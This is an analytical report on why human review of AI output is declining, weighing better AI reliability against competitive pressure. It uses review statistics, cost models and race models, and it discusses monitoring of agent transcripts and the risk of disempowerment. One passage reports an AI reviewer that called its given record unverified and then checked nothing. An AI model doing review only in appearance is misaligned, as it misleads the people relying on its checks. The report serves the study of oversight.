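# Is Human Review of AI Falling Because of Competition or Because AI Is More Reliable?

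## Human review of AI and two explanations for its decline

Human review of AI means a person checks an AI system's output or action before it takes effect or soon after. It is one form of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as people deliberately monitoring a system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce harm.

The form of review depends on the job. Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software with little step-by-step instruction. They usually submit their work as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, which an engineer reads before merging it into the program. In medical screening, software scores a scan for signs of disease, and a radiologist looks at the same scan before the clinic tells the patient anything. No one has time to approve each move a driverless car makes, so a remote supervisor responds when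 the car signals for help, and staff review recordings of unusual events afterwards.

People check a smaller share of what AI systems write and do than they did two years ago, at least in software, where the records are best but still conflict in places. One explanation is that the systems make fewer mistakes and so need less checking. Another is that firms cut checking to keep up with rivals and then cannot restore it. Bringing back the old level of review would waste a lot of skilled people's time if AI has simply improved, but if competition is responsible, firms may all be running a risk that none would have chosen alone.

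### What can fall

The review rate is the share of AI outputs or actions that a person checks. Review effort is the time and care the person spends on each one they check. Suppose a team reads all 100 of its agents' changes for two minutes each, then switches to reading only the 20 riskiest of the next 100 for fifteen minutes each. Its review rate falls from 100% to 20%, but its review effort rises, and its total reading time increases from 200 minutes to 300.

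Reviewers can also put in less effort while the share of changes they review stays the same. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of code on these changes fell to 46% of their starting level, and on changes with detected AI use to 36% of that level. Comments per line are only a rough measure of care, though. Regular contributors were submitting far more code by the end, and a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on a change three times as long leaves two-thirds fewer comments per line.

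A person can review an AI system by approving each step before it happens, or by monitoring the system and stopping it when necessary. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by which of five roles the user has: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user who moves from approver to observer checks fewer actions in advance but may step in more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports this pattern among experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent. Review can also decline when each person supervises more systems, even if the approval rules stay the same. Someone who goes from watching one car to watching twenty can still stop any of them, but gives each a twentieth of the attention.

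How much a decline in review matters depends on AI errors. The raw error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, measured on a fixed mix of tasks because people give harder tasks to better systems. The catch rate is the share of errors in reviewed items that the reviewer finds. An escaped error is an AI error that takes effect without any review catching it, and escaped harm is the expected cost of escaped errors per item. Say an agent produces 1,000 changes and 50 are wrong, a raw error rate of 5%. Engineers review 600 of the changes, picked without regard to difficulty, so those 600 include about 30 of the errors. With a catch rate of 80%, the engineers find 24. The other 26 of the 50 errors escape, and if each costs $200 to fix, escaped harm is $5.20 per change.

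To estimate these quantities, a firm needs an audit sample, a set of items it picks at random for full review regardless of its normal review rule. Without one, a firm that reviews less will find fewer errors and may wrongly conclude that the AI is making fewer.

### How far review has fallen

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest fall in human review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share that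 received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Yet the engineers were reviewing more pull requests than before. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If the starting review rate was 89%, then for every 89 pull requests people reviewed at the start, they reviewed about 211 at the end, out of totals of 100 and 310. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and He and colleagues attribute the lower review rate to that shortage. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so engineers were not singling out AI-written work for less review. These figures come from one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no cap on what developers could spend on AI tools.

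A blunter measure for agent-written code in public projects is the share of merged pull requests with no human reviewer. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an index of activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, put it at 44.3% of 230 pull requests between 7 May and 5 June 2026. A later edition, Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), put it at 54.5% of 268 between 16 July and 14 August. The margin of error on this ten-point rise is about nine points either way, even assuming the pull requests are independent. The mix of agents also changed. The later edition lists one newcomer, ZCode, for which people reviewed only 13.3% of merged changes, while the reviewed share for Claude Code rose from 33.3% to 44.4%. Two such snapshots are not enough to establish a trend.

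A longer series, reported by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), points the other way. More than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had dropped towards 14%, the usual figure for human-written ones. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author rereading their own work. Amplifying does not count the author of record as a reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that maintainers can also read a change without leaving a trace. It is therefore unclear whether the review rate for public projects is rising or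 falling. Even a constant unreviewed share would mean far more unreviewed code, because agents drafted more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimate that staff at the companies building the most capable models review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Without earlier figures for comparison, these don't show whether review has declined. Reading logs for bad behaviour is also a different job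 from checking code before it is merged.

### Two explanations, and who holds them

A decline in human review is reliability-driven if it would have happened even without rivals, because the raw error rate fell. It is competitive if it would not have happened without pressure from rivals. Firms feel that pressure as delay cost, which is what a firm loses to rivals because review slows it down, excluding the direct cost of the reviewer. A monopolist also has to pay its reviewers, but it loses no customers to a competitor while a change waits for review.

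Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so a single fall in review can be partly reliability-driven and partly competitive. If a firm cuts its review rate from 90% to 50%, and better AI alone would have taken it to 70%, then 20 points of the fall are reliability-driven and 20 are competitive, but nobody can observe the 70%.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight that work demands from the oversight that people achieve, which helps clarify how the two explanations differ. Under the reliability explanation, review fell because the work demanded less oversight, while under the competitive explanation, review fell further than demand did, leaving less oversight than the work requires.

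Some declines in human review fit neither explanation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and their inline comments fell by 22%, although the typical pull request stayed the same size. Approvals rose with each reviewer's own experience, even after controlling for calendar time, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved. The paper's preferred explanation is habit under a growing workload, though competition may have contributed to that workload.

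The competitive explanation predates most of this data. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a kind of natural selection in which companies must rely more on AI to stay competitive, the companies that use it best come to dominate, and the AI systems that spread are those that need little human intervention. On this view, human review can decline even if no manager thinks that is wise, because firms that keep more of it fall behind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) adds the concern that AI's influence could expand in ways people cannot reverse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues say their concern is the same as a risk Critch and Russell described in 2023, in which institutions gradually hand control to AI because competition rewards those that operate and trade faster.

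Pistillo and colleagues apply the argument to AI companies. Once agents do most of a job quickly, the steps left to people limit how fast it gets done, and each remaining human check takes up a larger share of the total time. Anthropic has reported that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies lose the most by waiting when they expect an early lead to become permanent. All of these writers argue from incentives. They give good reason to expect competition to reduce human review, but they don't estimate by how much.

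People who run the new review systems tend to say that the systems earned their trust. In the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic described a process of more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. The team dropped human review for particular files once automated review was catching every issue in them. After an incident, the team added the faulty change to the tests for later versions of the automated reviewer. Named owners still check all changes to the core of the product.

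In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, gives a similar account. A new AI reviewer only posts comments for human approval until staff trust it, and people continue to check a sample of automated approvals. The sample leans towards risky changes, so it can serve as an audit sample only if every change has a known chance of selection. But Clinton also gives speed as a reason. Once developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code. A firm without competitors would also like to ship sooner, so this doesn't prove that competition caused the decline, though it is where the cost of delay would show up. Anthropic also sells reviewing software, so its account should be treated with some caution.

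*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes a third position, arguing that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability, since even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. If so, neither better models nor competition lowers the review rate without someone at the firm deciding to lower it, under more or less pressure.

### Cause and persistence

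A ratchet is a decline in human review that is caused by pressure from rivals and persists after that pressure eases. A decline can have either property without the other, so there are four possible combinations of cause and persistence.

| | Review returns when the cause goes | Review stays low when the cause goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals caused the fall** | Two firms race to launch the same product. One stops reviewing minor changes for six weeks, launches, and starts reviewing them again. | **Ratchet.** A firm stops reviewing agent-written code to match a rival's pace and moves its reviewers to other work. The rival later leaves the market, but by then nobody at the firm knows the code well enough to review it. |
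| **Something else caused the fall** | A public hospital with no competitors drops its second reader because its software now misses very little. A new scanner makes the software less accurate, and the hospital brings the second reader back. | The same hospital relies on the software for ten years. When accuracy drops, it wants its second reader back, but its radiologists have lost the skill of reading scans unaided. |

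A low review rate after competitive pressure has eased does not establish a ratchet, because the AI may have improved so much in the meantime that a firm with no rivals would review just as little. In that case, a firm that cut review under pressure has no reason to return to its earlier review rate.

Reviewers' loss of skill needs separate treatment because it can occur with or without competition. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes how it happens without competition. People stay able to oversee a system by practicing the task, but the system now does that task for them. After the hundredth scan, a radiologist whose software is nearly always right drifts from evaluating the image to confirming the software's answer. The same loss can make it hard to reverse a cut in review that a firm first made under competitive pressure, so an observer who later finds that reviewers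 can no longer review has to ask how the cut began. The article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots get by flying without autopilot. An agreement among competitors to slow down might prevent the next cut, but it would not restore reviewers' skills.

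## When more reliable AI justifies less review

A firm with no rivals would still cut review as its AI improved, because reviewers cost money and would find fewer errors. How much it should cut depends on the cost of an error, the cost of review and how well reviewers find errors. The simple model below, made for this report as an illustration, combines these factors.

### The last unit of review

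Suppose each item an AI system produces is wrong with probability p, and an escaped error costs L. A unit of review effort, perhaps three minutes of an engineer's time, costs c. A reviewer who spends e units on an item catches an error in it with probability q(e), so q(e) is the catch rate. The firm chooses e to minimise escaped harm plus the cost of review:

pL(1 − q(e)) + ce

Review usually has diminishing returns. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, explain that early checking finds the conspicuous errors, while deeper checking means redoing a calculation, consulting other sources or asking an expert. The firm should therefore keep adding effort until

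pLq′(e) = c

where q′(e) is the rise in the catch rate per extra unit of effort. At that point the last unit of review averts exactly as much harm as it costs. If it averts more, the firm is reviewing too little. If even the first unit averts less than it costs, the firm should not review at all.

When the AI's error rate p falls and nothing else changes, each unit of review averts less harm, so the firm should review less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026) proves that a lower error rate never justifies more review, whatever the shape of the catch function. The shape does affect how much the firm should cut and how escaped harm changes.

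A common choice is q(e) = 1 − exp(−ke), which Lijo traces to Koopman's work on search theory in the 1940s. It describes someone who searches steadily with no idea where the error is. The best effort is then

e = (1/k) ln(pLk/c)

as long as that is above zero. Take L = $1,000, c = $5 and k = 0.5, so that the first unit of effort catches 39% of errors. If the AI is wrong 8% of the time, the firm should spend 4.16 units on each item, which costs about $21 and catches 87.5% of errors. At 2% it should spend 1.39 units, which costs about $7 and catches half. Review stops being worthwhile at an error rate of c/(kL), or 1%, so at 0.5% the right effort is zero.

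Escaped harm is the same at an AI error rate of 2% as at 8%. The AI makes a quarter as many errors, but reviewers miss four times the share of them, so one item in a hundred still has an escaped error, and escaped harm stays at c/k = $10 per item. The firm uses the whole improvement to save reviewer time. A better AI reduces escaped harm only when review has stopped, to $5 per item at an error rate of 0.5%. Lijo derives the same pattern, using minutes instead of dollars.

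The same reasoning applies to the review rate, because some items are riskier than others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a similar model, in which reviewers judge each draft's risk from warning signs such as vague citations or missing calculations, and pass any draft below a threshold unread. Suppose a firm has equal amounts of three kinds of work, with error rates of 16%, 3% and 2%. With the costs above, review is justified when the error rate exceeds 1%, so the firm should review all three. If a new model cuts every error rate by three quarters, only the first kind stays above 1%, and the justified review rate falls from 100% to a third.

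### When a reviewer can check everything

The steady $10 depends on the exponential catch function, under which no amount of review finds every error. Some checks can find every error, and for these let q(e) = 1 − (1 − e)², where e runs from 0 to 1 and e = 1 is a complete check. Now c is the price of a complete check. The condition on the last unit of review gives 1 − e = c/(2pL), so escaped harm is c²/(4pL). Escaped harm therefore rises as the AI improves and p falls, until review stops. The table compares the two functions, with a complete check priced at $20 so that review stops at the same error rate in both.

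| Raw error rate | Search that never finishes: effort | Escaped harm per item | Check that can finish: effort | Escaped harm per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.16 units | $10 | 87.5% of a complete check | $1.25 |
| 2% | 1.39 units | $10 | 50% of a complete check | $5 |
| 1% | none | $10 | none | $10 |
| 0.5% | none | $5 | none | $5 |

When a check can be carried to completion, cutting review as the AI's error rate falls from 8% to 2% quadruples the harm from errors that get past review. The cut is still justified on cost, because the combined cost of review and that harm drops from $18.75 to $15 per item.

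Which function fits better depends on the job. Lijo had one AI model review short financial briefs that other AI models had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, because by then it had checked every figure. Someone reading a large program for bugs never reaches a point where everything has been checked. Even in that kind of job, the share of drafts that go out wrong may not stay constant as the AI improves. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, Lijo calculates that the share is 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time.

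Escaped harm can therefore rise, fall or stay flat after a justified cut in review, so it is a poor test of whether a cut was justified. The condition on the last unit of review effort holds under both functions, and a firm can check it by having reviewers spend a little extra time on randomly chosen items. Suppose a firm with the exponential catch function and a 2% error rate has stopped reviewing. One unit of effort on each of 1,000 items would cost $5,000 and catch about eight errors that would have caused $8,000 in harm, so the firm has cut review too far.

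Financial auditors follow a stricter rule. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), the American standard on audit risk, allows auditors to accept a higher chance of missing a misstatement when misstatements are less likely, but requires them to keep the overall risk appropriately low. Similarly, a firm that kept the harm from missed errors at $1.25 per item could cut review from 87.5% of a complete check to 75%, but not to 50%, when the error rate fell from 8% to 2%. The stricter rule costs $1.25 more per item, which may be worth paying if the people harmed have no say in how much the firm reviews.

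### From fewer errors to less review

The argument that AI errs less, so less review is justified, needs several premises:

1. The AI is wrong less often on the work it now does.
2. An escaped error costs no more than before.
3. Reviewers can find the remaining errors as easily as before, at the same price.
4. The harm from many errors is the sum of the harm from each.
5. The firm knows the error rate.

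If all five are true, the firm should review each item less, or at least no more. People who reject the argument usually reject one of the five, or object that it covers only one item at a time.

### Harder and riskier work

A lower error rate on a test may not carry over to the firm's own work. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, asked software maintainers to judge agents' solutions to problems from a standard programming benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates. It still shows that a solution can pass the tests without being acceptable to maintainers.

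Average accuracy can also mislead. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, found that one model was 92.7% accurate across all its tasks but only 31.9% accurate at reconciliation, which means checking whether two sets of records agree and by how much. With the exponential catch function and the costs above, the model's average accuracy would justify about 4 units of review effort per item, but reconciliation needs 8.4.

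Firms also give better AI more important work. If the error rate falls from 8% to 2% while the cost of an escaped error rises from $1,000 to $4,000, pL stays the same, and so does the justified effort, at 4.16 units. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) stresses that agents' mistakes can be costly or irreversible. Some evidence suggests that the work is getting bigger. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would have needed, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent between April 2025 and June 2026. By these estimates, a small but growing fraction of contributor-days (one person's work in one day) produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Bigger changes leave more room for error, but they don't necessarily do more damage when they fail.

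The cost of an error also depends on whose losses the firm counts. If it pays only $200 of each $1,000 loss, it will stop reviewing once the error rate falls to 5%, even though review remains worthwhile for society as a whole until the rate falls to 1%. American negligence law uses a similar test, the Hand formula, which holds a defendant at fault for skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the formula. When a precaution is too expensive to be required, the risk remains, and someone other than the defendant may bear it.

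### Errors that are harder to find

A better AI may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Suppose the error rate halves from 8% to 4%, but k also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, because the remaining errors are subtler. The justified effort falls from 4.16 units to 2.77, and escaped harm doubles to $20 per item. The firm is right to review less, given what its reviewers can do, but its customers are worse off than with the old AI.

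How much review an AI system needs depends partly on how easily people can pick out its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied widely. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that errors have become rare. Incentives may make this worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that pay based on accuracy gives reviewers little reason to look hard when the AI is nearly always right.

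### Errors that come together

One flaw can make many items wrong at once, but adding up the expected cost of each error treats errors as separate events. Suppose a firm handles 1,000 items a day with an average error rate of 0.5%. That could mean five wrong items every day, or 1,000 wrong items on one day in 200. If staff can correct up to 50 errors a day at $1,000 each, and every further error costs $5,000, the average loss without review is $5 per item when errors are spread out and $24 when they come all at once. Some review would be worthwhile in the second case, even though the average error rate is below the 1% at which review would otherwise stop.

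Checking every item is an inefficient way to deal with this, though. A reviewer who checked three items on the bad day would find all three wrong. A small sample works less well if the errors have a rare trigger or are spread over many firms. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the concern, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021, that institutions using the same model will make the same mistakes. Each firm may then see only a few errors even though the total is large.

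Correlated errors matter more when a second AI does the checking. Suppose an AI author is wrong 2% of the time and an automated reviewer catches 80% of its errors. Then 0.4% of items are still wrong, and human review is no longer worth its cost. If the two systems share blind spots and the reviewer catches 30%, 1.4% are still wrong and some human review is justified. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would explain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that when systems share blind spots, the share of work counted as verified can look stable while real reliability falls. A firm should test an automated reviewer on the errors its own AI makes, because the reviewer may catch other errors much more often.

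### Learning the error rate through review

A firm learns its AI's error rate mainly by reviewing the AI's work. Statisticians study this as the apple-tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a worker in a packing plant who learns whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. A firm that stops reviewing can still learn from complaints and breakdowns, but these come late and reveal only the errors that someone notices.

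Human review corrects the AI's errors and also shows how reliable the AI is, a benefit that pLq′(e) = c leaves out. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method for choosing which AI estimates people should check that counts both benefits, using each human answer to learn how reliable the AI is on that kind of question. With the exponential catch function, a check thorough enough to catch 90% of errors costs about $23 but averts only $4.50 of harm when the error rate is 0.5%. If a software update then pushes the error rate back up to 8%, a firm that has stopped checking and doesn't notice loses $80 per item, when the right amount of review would have kept the total cost to $31. At 1,000 items a day, the difference is about $49,000 a day. Auditing ten random items a day with the $23 check would cost $230 a day and find the first error after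 about a day and a half on average.

Underestimating the error rate costs the firm more than overestimating it. If the true rate is 8% but the firm believes it is 0.8%, it stops reviewing and loses $49 per item compared with the best choice. If the true rate is 0.8% but the firm believes it is 8%, it reviews unnecessarily and loses only $14 per item.

In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer was told that drafts were wrong 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Warning it to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the record unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested one AI model following costs in its instructions, so people may behave differently, but it shows that a wrong belief about reliability can be enough to cause bad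 review.

A firm has to check many items to show that an AI is reliable enough to leave unchecked. By the rule Lijo uses, it would need to check 299 items thoroughly and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about 22% of the time. In practice, the firm would need a larger sample that allows for a few errors, and it would need to repeat the test when the model or the work changed.

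Manufacturers faced the same problem long before AI. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a rule under which a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none, depending on costs and the defect rate. Papadakis points out that the rule assumes that the process that makes the parts is continuously monitored and that no batch comes from a period when the process was out of control. A factory could therefore safely drop inspection only if someone was still measuring quality where the parts were made. In several of the cases Papadakis examined, the process never became good enough for the factory to stop inspecting every part.

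### More output and more total harm

Total harm can rise while harm per item falls. With the exponential catch function, a drop in the error rate from 2% to 0.5% reduces escaped harm from $10 to $5 per item. If output also grows from 1,000 to 3,000 items a week, total escaped harm rises from $10,000 to $15,000 a week. Naito (2026) uses this reasoning in *Flow-by-Flow* to reject the claim that more accurate AI will make supervision easier in fields such as patent examination, litigation and peer review. Naito argues that what people can tolerate in these fields depends on the absolute number of serious failures.

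This doesn't by itself justify more review of each item. Volume does not appear in pLq′(e) = c, and the extra 2,000 items presumably do some good. Holding total harm at $10,000 through review would take 0.81 units of effort per item and cost about $12,000 a week to avert $5,000 of harm. Volume does matter if failures become more damaging as they accumulate, for instance because courts can't correct them fast enough. It also matters if many of the extra items are hardly worth having, but then producing fewer would be better than reviewing more. Naito proposes limiting how much work institutions admit for review.

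More output can also make review more expensive, because reviewers are scarce. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, only 40% gets done, even if the AI is no more reliable than before.

Bartolucci and Vivo model how a sensible reviewer handles a long queue. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a longer queue raises c, the cost of reviewer time. In their example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and c triples. The reviewer, who used to examine any draft with more than an 11% chance of error, now examines only those above 33%. Review falls as errors become more likely, yet the last unit of review still averts losses equal to its cost. A cut can therefore pass that test when the AI has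 not improved, because the firm has too few reviewers for its output. Delay cost can produce the same result, since the firm then loses customers as well as paying wages for each hour of review.

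## How competition can push review down and keep it down

A firm with rivals has to count delay cost as well as the reviewer's time. If the delay cost comes to λ dollars per unit of review effort, the firm stops adding effort where

pLq′(e) = c + λ

A monopolist would add review until pLq′(e) = c. The delay cost leads a competing firm to buy less review, just as a pay rise for reviewers would, even though the AI makes as many errors as before and each error costs as much.

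Developers of AI models face this pressure too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. How much a firm loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do. Customers will put up with a two-day wait if every supplier takes two days, but some will leave if another supplier delivers the same afternoon. So when one firm cuts review, the others lose more by delaying.

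### Two firms cutting review in turn

Take two identical firms with the exponential catch function and the costs used earlier. The AI is wrong 8% of the time, an escaped error costs $1,000, and a unit of review costs $5. Without competition, each firm would spend 4.16 units of effort per item. Now suppose the delay cost, in dollars per unit, is

λ = 1 + 2(4.16 − rival's effort)

These numbers are invented for illustration. The firm loses $1 per unit of review even when its rival reviews fully, because reviewing slightly less would make it faster and win it some customers. It loses another $2 for each unit of review effort the rival drops.

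The best effort is now 2 ln(40/(5 + λ)). In the first round, each firm sees its rival at 4.16 units, faces a delay cost (λ) of $1, and cuts to 3.79. In the second round, each sees that its rival has also cut, which raises the delay cost to $1.73, so both cut again to 3.56.

| Round | Delay cost per unit | Review effort | Catch rate | Escaped harm per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before competition | $0 | 4.16 | 87.5% | $10.00 |
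| 1 | $1.00 | 3.79 | 85.0% | $12.00 |
| 2 | $1.73 | 3.56 | 83.2% | $13.46 |
| 3 | $2.19 | 3.43 | 82.0% | $14.38 |
| Where it settles | $2.76 | 3.28 | 80.6% | $15.51 |

Each cut is a little over half the size of the one before, so effort settles at about 3.28 units. The raw error rate is still 8%, but about 15.5 items in every 1,000 now go out with errors, compared with 10 before. The original $1 of pressure accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in effort, and the rest comes from the firms reacting to each other.

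Neither firm makes a mistake along the way. At the end, one more unit of review would prevent $7.76 of harm for $5 of reviewer time, but each firm declines it because the extra review would also lose the firm $2.76 of business.

The result depends heavily on how strongly the firms react. If each unit the rival drops costs a firm $4 instead of $2, effort settles at 2.02 units and escaped harm reaches about $29 per item, from the same initial $1. So evidence that firms feel some competitive pressure is not enough to predict how far review will fall.

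### When the cut becomes a ratchet

The fall to 3.28 units is a competitive decline but not yet a ratchet, because the pressure that caused it is still there. If the two firms merged, λ would drop to zero and the merged firm would go back to 4.16 units, because the best level of effort depends only on current costs, not on the history of the race.

Competition can keep review down if review is expensive to restore. Going back from 3.28 to 4.16 units adds $4.39 of reviewer time per item and averts $5.51 of escaped harm, a gain of $1.12. If hiring, training and other restoration costs exceed about $1.12 per item, the firm is better off leaving review at the lower level, and the decline persists. At 1,000 items a day, the gain is $1,120 a day, so a firm that had to spend $500,000 on hiring and training would need about 450 days to earn it back. A manager who expects the work to change within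 a year would not make that investment.

The gain is small because 3.28 units is close to the best level, where extra review costs almost as much as it saves. A fairly modest restoring cost can therefore keep a moderate cut in place. In the version where effort falls to 2.02 units, going back would gain the firm about $8.40 per item, so only a much larger restoring cost would stop it. But a firm that has cut that deeply has probably dismissed more of its reviewers, which raises the restoring cost.

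Restoring review can be expensive because the firm has to replace the reviewers it dismissed, those who stayed may have lost their skill, and customers used to fast delivery may resent a slower service. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes two ways the supply of reviewers can shrink. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so firms that automate that work stop training their future reviewers. Senior experts also turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Like the loss of skill, both can happen without competition.

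Review can also stay low because each firm's low review puts pressure on the other. In the version where each unit of review the rival drops costs a firm $4, suppose the initial $1 of pressure disappears. If both firms were at 4.16 units, they would stay there, since neither would face any delay cost. But if both started at 2.02 units, they would climb only to about 2.41, because each would still lose business to the other's speed. This differs from a ratchet because the pressure has not gone away, so it needs a different remedy. An agreement to return to full review together would help, but rebuilding a firm's review team would not if the firm still had good reason not to use it.

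### One firm, all firms and the public

A cut in review can be the right choice for a firm and still be bad for its industry. When customers merely switch suppliers, one firm's loss from delay is the other's gain, so the two cancel out. If the two firms in the example chose together, they would ignore λ and keep review at 4.16 units. When they compete, each ends up $1.12 per item worse off, and neither gains customers because both have cut review equally.

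People outside the two firms may want more review than the firms would choose even if they decided jointly. Suppose each escaped error costs the firm $1,000 and causes outsiders another $1,000 in uncompensated losses. Counting both losses, the best level of review effort is 5.55 units.

| Whose interest | Losses counted | Best review effort | Cost to everyone per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, with its rival at 3.28 | Its own, plus delay cost | 3.28 | $47.43 |
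| Both firms together | Their own | 4.16 | $40.79 |
| The public | Everyone's | 5.55 | $37.73 |

In this example, an agreement between the firms to stop racing would achieve about two-thirds of the possible improvement. It would not achieve the rest, because the firms have no reason of their own to go beyond 4.16. Making them liable for the outsiders' losses would give them a reason to do so.

But some of the delay cost reflects a real benefit of speed. A customer who gets a security fix a day earlier is better off, whichever firm supplies it. If faster delivery is worth $1 to customers for each unit of review the firm skips, and errors hurt nobody outside the firms, the best level of review effort overall is 3.79 units. Competition's cut from 4.16 to 3.79 is then an improvement, and only the further fall to 3.28 is a loss.

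Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a price war is a race that leaves every company worse off but mostly benefits the public. Their example of a race that harms the public is pollution. A race to cut review is more like a price war when the customers who benefit from the speed are also the ones harmed by the errors, and more like pollution when the errors harm other people.

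### What published race models find

Most formal models of AI races are about who will build very powerful AI first. They treat safety as a single quantity, of which human review would be only one part, and the harm they consider is usually a catastrophe. They are still the closest published analysis of how competition can make developers less careful even when the technology has not become safer.

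*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) began this line of work with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team that lowers its safety level is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster.

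Suppose capability varies over the same range as safety, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Two teams would then each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, both take full precautions. If the original two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a close race gives the leader reason to take risks.

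Armstrong and colleagues use the term "persistent ratchet effect" only for the step-by-step reduction in safety, as in the rounds above. Their model has no stage at which the rivalry ends, so it cannot show whether safety would recover afterwards.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once someone succeeds. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning can make firms want rules that bind all of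 them, so a company that asks for mandatory review while cutting its own may be sincere.

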